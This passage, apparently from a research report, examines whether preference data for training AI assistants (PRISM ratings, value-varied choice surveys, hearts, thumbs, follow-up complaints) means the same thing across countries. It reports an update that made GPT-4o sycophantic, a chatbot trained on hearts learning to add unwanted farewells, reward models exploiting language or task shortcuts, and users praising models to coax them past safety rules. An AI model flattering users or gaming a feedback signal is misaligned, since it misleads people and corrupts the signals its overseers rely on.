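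Style may matter more than its share of the total variation suggests, because that total includes differences in how generously people use the slider, which no feature of an answer can explain. If such differences made up half of the variation, the same features would account for 12% of the rest. The researchers had also told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, which left little room for length to have an effect.

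The remaining 94% mixes cultural and personal taste with scale use, subject matter, answer quality and carelessness, so it is not a measure of taste. Kirk and colleagues suggest adding a separate term for each participant, which would correct for how generously each person rates overall but not for a habit of using only part of the slider.

### Choices between answers that differ on purpose

Another limitation of PRISM, which affects comparisons as much as ratings, is that people can only express a preference between the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every model gives secular comfort, both groups have to choose among secular answers and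 will look alike in the data.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, found that this happens often. They gave everyday prompts to 21 AI models and classified the answers by the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned toward traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned toward survival values. They also used PRISM's prompts to try to train models toward each end of the two axes. Four standard training methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers but much better with more varied ones. A lack of regional differences in PRISM could therefore mean that the answers were too similar to reveal any.

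Zhang and colleagues wrote a survey that avoids this problem. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. The survey had these steps:

1. The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing.
2. For each prompt, they prepared one balanced answer and two that leaned toward opposite ends of a known value dimension. For 70% of the prompts, this was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map.
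3. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.
4. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from a Llama model.
5. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along the dimension and averaged each person's scores. They left out choices of the ordinary answer in their main analysis.

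In all five countries, most people's averages were near the balanced position, but a substantial share fell in each quadrant of the map. A developer who gave every Italian the average Italian's preferred answer would therefore serve many Italians badly.

The spread probably overstates how much people differ, because each average is based on few choices. A participant would see about 14 prompts on the map's two axes, or about seven per axis if the prompts were evenly divided. If people chose at random among the three prepared answers, their averages would also cluster around 0.5, but about a quarter would be above 0.7 or below 0.3 on a given axis. The researchers could estimate how much of the spread is real by checking whether people's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

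The same problem affects the study's best-known figure, that the models' English answers match the values of only 41% of people. Each model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, so it varies less by chance than a person's score does. But the models do seem to lean toward secular, self-expression values, since almost all their scores fell in that quadrant, while people's scores were centered on the balanced position.

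#### Why the choices are easier to interpret than PRISM's ratings

The survey removes several of the alternative explanations that complicate PRISM:

| Possible source of a false difference | PRISM | Zhang and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh or generous use of the scale | Affects the scores but not each person's ranking | No scale to use |
| Different subjects | Participants write their own prompts | Everyone draws from the same 60 prompts |
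| Answers that are too similar | Common | Answers differ along a chosen dimension |
| Trouble with English | All participants use English | Most participants read their own language |
| An unusual sample | Paid online workers | Nationally representative samples |

If someone gives a PRISM answer 80, we can't tell from the score whether they liked its values, its tone or its accuracy. The survey's prepared answers differ mainly in the values they express, so a person who repeatedly picks the traditional one across unrelated subjects probably prefers traditional answers. But a single choice could be due to a phrase they happened to like.

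The survey still depends on some assumptions. A participant may pick the answer that seems most proper instead of the one they would rather receive, and a comparison can't distinguish the two. Someone who avoids strong positions may keep choosing the balanced answer, much as some people choose the midpoint of a rating scale. Countries may also differ in how often people chose the ordinary Llama answer, in which case leaving those choices out would remove different kinds of people in each country.

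The value labels are also open to doubt. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of AI models and European values, notes that Alemán and Woods found the survey dimensions behind the map comparable only among advanced post-industrial democracies, which would exclude Brazil and India. However, the participants were choosing actual answers rather than filling in the World Values Survey. If more people in India than in France choose a particular answer, that difference is real even if the map is flawed, but it is uncertain whether the answer represents the same value in both countries.

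Zhang and colleagues then built an open dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. To get varied answers, they asked a single model to produce four that represent diverse values. In tests on the survey's prompts, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets, so researchers can compare how different people respond to the same choice.

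### When people would accept more than one answer

A rater who chooses one answer may still find the others acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden Consensus* in Malaysia, where people from several ethnic, religious and regional groups may judge the same answer by different standards. For example, a person asked when the country became independent may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

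The researchers turned topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts into prompts, each with three AI answers. Twenty participants judged whether each answer was acceptable, and could accept all three or none. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, which gave 321 preference events (one person's verdicts on the three answers to one prompt). For 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable answers.

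The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, rather than several distinct bodies of opinion. They accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each verdict were random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would still have two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded answers made sense from a particular local perspective.

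Participants accepted nearly two of the three answers on average, which is still useful for interpreting comparisons. Suppose 60% of people in one country choose answer A, 60% in another choose answer B, and nearly everyone in both would accept either. The comparisons would suggest a cultural conflict, but an assistant could give both countries the same answer without much harm. Asking people which answers are acceptable would reveal this, but their responses would again depend on a reporting threshold, because some people call an answer acceptable if they can tolerate it and others only if they like it.

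The study cannot show whether Malaysia's ethnic groups differ, because it had only 20 participants and the researchers assigned prompts at random without ensuring that each group judged every prompt. But Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which views did vary within the country. Overall, 49% supported special privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples and 48% preferred equal treatment, but 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A nationally representative rater pool would look evenly split on this question even though some groups lean clearly to one side.

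### Inconsistent raters

All these comparisons between groups assume that each person rates fairly consistently. In their analysis of repeated PRISM ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person gave a greeting three very different scores. They also found 683 cases in which a participant had rated two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

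A similar analysis of PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, used only seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs that meant the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

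In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. This suggests that the inconsistency was not only random noise, which would largely cancel out in an average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The limits of the scale may also contribute, because a person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however carelessly they read. A filter for consistency could then favor people who use the top of the scale, and the 18.6% would partly reflect a change in response style. The researchers say it is an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

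They also tested whether raters' demographics, politics, psychological traits or behavior predicted who was inconsistent, and found that these explained little or none of the inconsistency. This makes it harder to dismiss a disagreement between groups as carelessness by one of them. But with only 100 raters, the analysis could have missed small differences.

Removing inconsistent raters can also make a false cultural difference look larger. Suppose half the raters in each of two countries answer at random and give a blunt answer an average helpfulness score of 50. The other half in country A read "helpful" as "informative" and score it 80, while the other half in country B read it as "considerate" and score it 40. The national averages are 65 and 45. Removing the random raters changes the averages to 80 and 40, which doubles the gap. The remaining raters would all pass any consistency test,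 yet people in both countries might still prefer to receive the blunt answer.

### Whether anyone has tested for invariance

An invariance test could detect some of these differences in meaning, but dataset builders tend to rely on other safeguards. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and checked that raters within each culture agreed with one another. This is a good check on quality within a culture, but it doesn't show whether an 8 from a Japanese speaker means the same as an 8 from an Arabic speaker.

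In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Participants read a definition of each quality, then rated items from a shared pool in English or German. The researchers say the definitions ensured a consistent interpretation across cultures. Definitions may help, but the D3CODE experiment gives reason to doubt that they ensure consistency, since regional differences in offensiveness ratings remained significant even among people who had read a definition.

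When participants rate several qualities, researchers can partly check whether response style explains a difference between groups. In Ali and colleagues' data, Black participants rated answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than White participants did, but the two groups' ratings of toxicity, bias and helpfulness did not differ significantly. A habit of agreeing with every statement should have raised all five ratings, so it is an unlikely explanation, although Black participants may still have understood "sensitive" and "emotionally aware" differently.

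As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of measurement invariance between countries for a dataset of preferences over AI answers. The literature is large and scattered, so such a test may have been published and received little notice. But Ghafouri and colleagues recommended in 2026 that the field start using tests for differential item functioning.

After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their favorite answer on qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness. Researchers could use factor analysis to test whether these ratings relate to one another in the same way across regions. The results would be hard to interpret, because most of the ratings are near the top of the scale and few participants come from any one country. The qualities may also be too different to count as measures of a single preference.

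Zhang and colleagues' survey is better suited to the purpose because it has many prompts for each value dimension, and each prompt reached about 5,000 people. Researchers could match people in Italy and India who chose equally traditional answers on the other prompts, then check whether they answered a particular prompt differently. If Indians picked the "traditional" answer to a question about travel far more often than matched Italians did, the answer might not represent tradition in India, or its translation might have changed its appeal.

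Such a test would miss a norm that pushed people toward the same kind of answer on every prompt. To detect one, researchers would need evidence beyond the choices. Community Alignment has some, because annotators explained 44% of their judgments in writing. If people in two countries chose the same answer, but one group praised its accuracy and the other its courtesy, that would suggest the two groups had different preferences.

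## Thumbs, hearts, continued use and conversation length in deployed assistants

Few users of a deployed assistant give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, but companies still want it because it comes from actual customers and in larger quantities than any rating project could afford. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained assistants on this feedback.

### Meta's heart reactions

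Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs as a training signal, partly because hearts had the strongest positive link with retention. They counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. When a user's rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs down.

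These differences are modest. If 30% of users normally came back, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 31.6%. The differences also don't show that people return because of the answers they heart. Han and colleagues adjusted for first-day activity, such as the number of prompts, but do not mention adjusting for country. If people in one country tap hearts freely and have cheap mobile data, hearts and retention would be correlated even if neither depended on the quality of the answers.

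The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and tested whether it could predict how users would react to new versions of a chatbot. Ten versions answered the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when they tried that version. Meta can therefore estimate before a release whether a version will receive more hearts. But if users in a few countries supply most of the hearts, a reward model could predict the total well while learning little about what everyone else likes.

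Han and colleagues then trained two versions of the chatbot partly on predicted hearts and compared them with a baseline. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
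| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Answers became more cheerful, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also said things like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the conversation wasn't over. In the training data, users often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so training rewarded farewells even where they made no sense.

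Han and colleagues split the results by type of use and found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They report no results by country or language. As in the earlier example of two groups with different reporting thresholds, the overall rate could therefore have risen even if users in some countries liked the new answers less.

A breakdown by country would have been informative only for countries with a lot of traffic. For every million prompts across all countries, the baseline would have received about 50 hearts from a country with 5% of the traffic. A 28% gain there would mean 14 more hearts, which chance could easily produce.

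Users from different cultures might well react differently to some of the changes in tone. In one high-scoring answer, the assistant wished a user who had expressed gratitude "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Some people would find this warm, and others too religious or too familiar. The heart data would not distinguish a user who disliked it from one who never taps the heart.

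### Why thumbs and replies made poor training targets

A later Meta project reached a more cautious view of user reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several signals, including hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes. Predicted thumbs up and predicted replies agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But the researchers concluded that such signals were unsuitable as direct training targets, for four reasons:

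- Users often skip the thumbs up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and react only to the final answer. The predicted thumbs therefore favor long answers over questions about what the user meant.
- Thumbs up cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by type of task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions by recognizing the task instead of judging the answer.
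- The reward models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues ended up using predicted thumbs up and replies only as extra scores when choosing among candidate answers for a training set.

The shortcut with task types could also arise with language or country, though this is an inference, as neither Meta paper tests for it. Suppose an assistant receives the same number of thumbs ratings in each of two languages, and 80% are up in one and 50% in the other. A reward model that scored answers only by their language would rank a random answer with a thumbs up above a random answer with a thumbs down 66% of the time, counting ties as half. It would look moderately accurate without having learned anything about quality.

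Even if people in two countries would react identically to the same answer, their ratios of thumbs up to thumbs down can differ because they use assistants for different tasks. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia makes up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reports that coding questions are nearly three times as common in India as in the median country. If people react differently to images than to code, the ratio will differ between Brazil and India.

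Scoring answers partly by their language does little harm when a system compares several answers to one prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. It matters more when scores are compared across prompts. To build one of their training sets, Nie and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and kept the best one only if its score passed a fixed threshold. If that score depended partly on language, fewer answers would pass in languages with few thumbs up, and the next model would learn less from people who use those languages.

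The shortcut would also matter if the candidate answers were in different languages. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model favored English answers to Hindi prompts, and the chatbot sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English. After the researchers collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on the failures, language mismatches fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test. The reward model was apparently trained on annotators' judgments rather than thumbs, but the case shows that a preference for one language can get into a reward model and change what users receive.

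Han and colleagues' tests don't rule out such shortcuts in the heart data. Their reward model scored 0.85 on a measure of how often it ranks an answer with a heart above one without. But the two answers came from different conversations, so the model could have gotten part of that score by recognizing companionship chats. In another experiment, training on single labeled answers rather than pairs reduced accuracy by only 3%. But Han and colleagues created the single labels by randomly keeping either the preferred or the rejected answer from each pair, so the model had no shortcut to learn from topics or languages with a systematically higher share of positive labels.

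### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In this early assessment, OpenAI doesn't report how much the thumbs signal contributed on its own.

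Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". Neither statement breaks down the thumbs ratings or the live test results by country, so it is unclear whether users everywhere rewarded flattery.

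Even a sincere thumbs up may not reflect what is good for the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs up more often than the baseline. In other conversations, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

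Sharma and colleagues suggest two explanations. Short-term approval may conflict with people's long-term interests, or people may have a lasting wish to defer to the AI. A thumbs up would look the same in either case, and the balance between the two could differ across cultures because people may differ in how much they value making such decisions themselves.

### What makes a conversation long

Developers disagree about whether a long conversation is a good sign, and length appears to depend heavily on the task. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an AI model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Conversations about private, easily reversed tasks averaged 6.5 turns, compared with 12.4 for high-stakes tasks such as regulatory filings.

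The mix of tasks alone could therefore make conversations longer in one country than in another. If half of one country's conversations were low-stakes and half were high-stakes, they would average 9.5 turns. If another country's were 80% low-stakes and 20% high-stakes, they would average 7.7. The first country's conversations would be 23% longer even if people in both countries liked the answers equally.

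Problems also make conversations longer. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of these, for instance by supplying missing information or restating the request. Many of these attempts worked, and when users corrected a factual error, the friction led to progress 76.8% of the time. A long conversation can therefore include a failure and still end well.

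Courtesy probably adds little to the average conversation length. The AI model classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. But these figures combine all countries and could hide countries where people routinely thank the assistant. A thank-you and the assistant's reply would double the length of a conversation of one question and one answer. Nie and colleagues' ten-minute rule counts a quick thank-you, a complaint and an eager new question all as continuing the conversation.

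Short conversations are just as ambiguous, because users leave both when they are satisfied and when they give up. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was an abrupt, unexplained ending. In many cases, the user wrote only one message and so never reacted to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%.

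Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though most failures were still invisible. AI models identified the failures in both analyses, and some users may have been happy with answers these models faulted. Because all the conversations were in English, the study can't show whether users hide their dissatisfaction more in some languages than in others.

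How people use answers also varies by country. Shao and colleagues compared 19 countries using an index of how well governments are prepared to use AI. Users in countries with higher scores more often asked for explanations (a correlation of 0.54) and less often took the answer as it was (a correlation of −0.46). Claude taught users something at similar rates everywhere, so its behavior probably doesn't explain the pattern.

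If people in some countries tend to take an answer and leave, their conversations will be shorter for reasons unrelated to how much they like the assistant. Chai Research's rule of counting the last few answers before a user leaves as failures would be wrong for these users. The evidence for this difference is tentative because the correlation for direct use is barely statistically significant, with only 19 countries. The AI model also had to infer direct use from the transcript, where a person who copied the answer may look the same as one who gave up without saying so.

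### What brings people back

People are unlikely to return to an assistant out of politeness, as they might give a thumbs-up or say thank you. But whether they return depends on its price, their internet connection and the available alternatives, as well as on how much they like it. A person may keep using a mediocre assistant because few handle their language well, or leave a good one because they have many others to choose from.

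Growth figures are also weak evidence of preference. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower levels of human development. Fast growth there doesn't show that people like ChatGPT more, because these countries may have started with few users and OpenAI offers free and low-cost plans. The report also found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages per day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, so greater use may partly reflect people discovering new things to do with the assistant.

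In Japan, different signals could suggest opposite attitudes to chatbots. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that the share of people using chatbots rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later, on average, across the countries it covers, and more than doubled in Japan. Yet in Harzing's surveys, Japanese respondents agreed with statements less than respondents from any other country. A developer therefore couldn't safely conclude from low ratings alone that Japanese users were unimpressed, or from growth alone that they were enthusiastic. The OECD's figures are also estimates from web traffic, which are less reliable for small countries and exclude AI built into other products.

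The way a company calculates engagement can add further distortions. Nie and colleagues measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the product during a week, and *depth*, the average amount of use among people who used it. Their best versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. Depth can rise simply because light users leave. If five people send 30 messages each and five others send 2 each, the average is 16, but it rises to 30 if the light users stop.

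Breadth would show this loss, which is a good reason to report both. But if the light users were mostly in countries where data is expensive, the company would also need figures for each country to see whom it was losing. Nie and colleagues used language and region to keep their training data representative, but they report engagement for all users together.

### What the logs can show

Logs are most reliable for comparing two versions of an assistant within one country. If a company randomly assigns Brazilian users to an old or a new version, tapping habits, prices and internet connections will be about the same in both groups. A higher rate of thumbs up for the new version suggests that Brazilian users like it better, unless it just created more occasions to tap, as Meta's farewells did. The company still can't compare the size of the gain with the gain in Japan, because the same rise in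 satisfaction produces fewer extra taps where people need to be more satisfied before they tap.

Comparing a group with its own usual behavior can also help. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, did this with 6.8 million tweets about AI in 14 languages, sent up to May 2023. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), Korean tweets about chatbots averaged 0.199, compared with 0.279 for ordinary Korean tweets. English tweets about chatbots averaged 0.175, compared with 0.116 for ordinary English tweets. Korean speakers were therefore more negative than usual about chatbots and English speakers more positive, even though the chatbot average was slightly higher in Korean.

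A company could compare how often users in a country give a heart to one type of answer with the average for all answers there. This would help it find out which answers those users prefer, but not how satisfied they are overall. If they disliked every answer equally, each type would still match the average.

Public usage data can't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers messages per person, topics and whether people are asking for information, requesting a task or expressing themselves, but it has no measure of satisfaction.

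To interpret the logs, a company needs to ask some users directly. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) studied chat conversations in which users reported whether they were dissatisfied with the answer they had just received. A company could put the same question to a random sample of users in each country and compare their replies with their logged behavior.

Suppose 0.2% of answers receive a heart in one country and 0.05% in another, but users in both say they are satisfied with 70% of answers. If users give hearts only to answers that satisfy them, they do so for about 0.29% of those answers in the first country and 0.07% in the second. The fourfold difference would then come from how readily users give hearts, provided that "satisfied" means the same thing in both countries.

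## Follow-up messages and edits as signs of dissatisfaction

Users who never rate a response may still show dissatisfaction by replying "no, I meant the other one" or rewriting half of a draft before sending it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's developers. Users gave a thumbs up or down in only 2% of conversations, but about 67% of conversations contained a follow-up message that software could analyze for signs of satisfaction. The rest had only one user message, so they contained no written reaction.

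### Turning a reply into a label

Voice assistants learned from follow-ups before chatbots did. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a method on Amazon's Alexa. Signs of dissatisfaction include interrupting the assistant, abandoning a request, rephrasing it, and starting the next one with "no" or "I said". Suppose someone asks for a song, gets the wrong one and asks again in simpler words. If the second attempt brings no sign of dissatisfaction, the method treats the system's interpretation of the second request as correct for both. In a test on 2,000 requests, the retrained system interpreted 367 better than before and 196 worse.

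This method works only if people keep objecting until they get what they want. If users in one country tend to give up quietly after the second attempt, the system may learn that its second wrong interpretation was correct.

For chatbots, developers can ask a language model to read each conversation and label the user's replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses five labels, four of them negative. The last column below gives other reasons someone might write such a message, and is not part of the paper's scheme.

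| Label | What the user does | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Praises the answer | Courtesy |
| Rephrasing | Asks the same thing in other words | The user noticed a mistake in their own wording |
| Error, no correction | Says that the answer is wrong | The user is testing whether the assistant will change its mind |
| Error with correction | Says how to fix the answer | The user forgot to mention something |
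| Request for clarification | Asks for missing information | A good answer made the user curious |

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from two public collections. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models. Feedback appeared in 88% of users' second messages in WildChat (30 of 34) and 58% in LMSYS-Chat-1M (43 of 74). Feedback was also common in later messages, and little of it was positive.

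These rates are high partly because a request for more information counts as negative feedback. Someone who starts with a short question and adds details later will look less satisfied than someone who writes a long first message. If this habit varies by country, the apparent rate of dissatisfaction will too.

Automatic labeling adds errors. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback, it found only 36% of the feedback that human readers had found, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer models probably do better overall, but comparisons between countries also require equal accuracy in each language. If a model catches 60% of complaints in one language and 30% in another, speakers of the first will seem to complain twice as often even if both groups complain equally often.

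Praise can also be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request. Some LMSYS users praised a model to coax it into breaking its safety rules.

### Whether training on complaints helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints could improve a model. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to replace the ones users had complained about, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations.

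Of the two tests, MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results of training on WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, new answers from the prompt | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
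| Conversations with complaints, new answers from the prompt | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, new answers from the prompt and complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave both models their best scores on the short questions and their worst on the complex ones. With LMSYS conversations, using them raised only Vicuna's score on the short questions and again lowered both models' scores on the complex ones.

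Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess what users want but haven't said. This helps with a vague question, but in a detailed request the user has already said what they want, and guessing may lead the model away from the instructions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that complaints may teach lessons that are useful only for easier tasks. If the first explanation is right, the model may learn unstated wishes from people who complain often and apply them to people who want something else.

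Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are useful but that the usual evaluations don't show their value. They asked two models to improve 1,000 answers that had drawn complaints in real English conversations, both with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, and the smaller model in 26% and 53%.

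Another AI model then compared the two revisions of each answer and often picked the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in good answers. When the larger model acted as judge, it picked the corrected version in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error without help, but in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. They conclude that users supply information that models lack, so models have trouble recognizing its value. This could affect Liu and colleagues' results, because GPT-4 graded both of their tests.

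The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these percentages suggest. An AI model judged whether each problem was fixed by checking whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favors revisions written in response to the complaint. Human judgments agreed only weakly with the model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much better for the planted errors (0.81), where feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions rather than training, so training on complaints could still make a model worse at complex tasks.

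Their study also shows how a developer could unintentionally discard cultural preferences. They kept only the 47.9% of complaints that an AI model classified as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For example, they treated a request to make a pasta recipe vegan as a personal preference. But a preference can be common in one country and rare elsewhere. A filter that sorts preferences only into universal and personal would either impose such a preference on everyone or remove it.

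### Self-reported dissatisfaction in four languages

*Beyond Fluent Responses*, by Saito, Numaya and colleagues, uses ChatGPT users' own reports of which answers dissatisfied them, whereas the studies above infer dissatisfaction from what users wrote. It is therefore the most direct evidence on whether follow-up messages reveal dissatisfaction equally well in different languages.

The researchers used existing conversations in English, Polish and Spanish, and collected new ones in Japanese. They labeled a message "dissatisfied" if it came right after an answer the user had reported as dissatisfying, even if the message contained no complaint. They then tried to identify these messages automatically.

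One of their methods looks for unusual messages by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then measuring how far it lies from similar texts. The researchers gave it four kinds of input: the assistant's answer, the user's next message, both together, or the user's next message with their previous one. The last combination can reveal a change in how the user writes.

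They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really express dissatisfaction, and recall is the share of messages expressing dissatisfaction that the method flags. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of all messages that express dissatisfaction. This baseline varies by language, so a score is hard to interpret without it.

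| | English | Polish | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 107 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Dissatisfied messages | 147 of 824 | 20 of 152 | 6 of 29 | 50 of 192 |
| Baseline | 17.8% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 26.1% |
| Answer only | 26.2% | 32.8% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
| Next message only | 20.0% | 15.9% | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| Answer and next message | 27.5% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| Previous and next messages | 32.8% | 16.7% | 30.6% | 30.7% |

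In English, adding the user's previous message raised the score from 20.0% to 32.8%. It helped most with short messages and changes of style. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop and then just wrote "SHORTER", which is easier to recognize as a complaint next to the original request. In the other languages, adding the previous message helped little or not at all, and adding the assistant's answer worked better.

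The English result depends on the method, so this apparent difference may not be cultural or linguistic. The figures above use OpenAI's software to convert text into numbers. With an older model, BERT, adding the previous message raised the English score only from 21.2% to 22.0%. For the best classifier trained on labeled English messages, adding the previous message raised the score from 33.1% to 33.2%.

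The other samples are too small to support a firm conclusion about culture. The Spanish sample has only six dissatisfied messages, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the score by at least 13 points. Adding the previous message raised the Spanish score by 5 points with OpenAI's software but lowered it by 15 with BERT. The English test also used separate data to establish what ordinary messages look like, whereas the smaller samples were used both for that and for the test itself.

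The baselines also account for most of the gap between the languages. The user's next message alone scored 31.7% in Japanese and 20.0% in English, but these scores are only 5.6 and 2.2 points above their baselines. The small difference between these margins is not evidence that Japanese messages reveal more or that Japanese users hide their dissatisfaction better.

#### When repetition is a complaint

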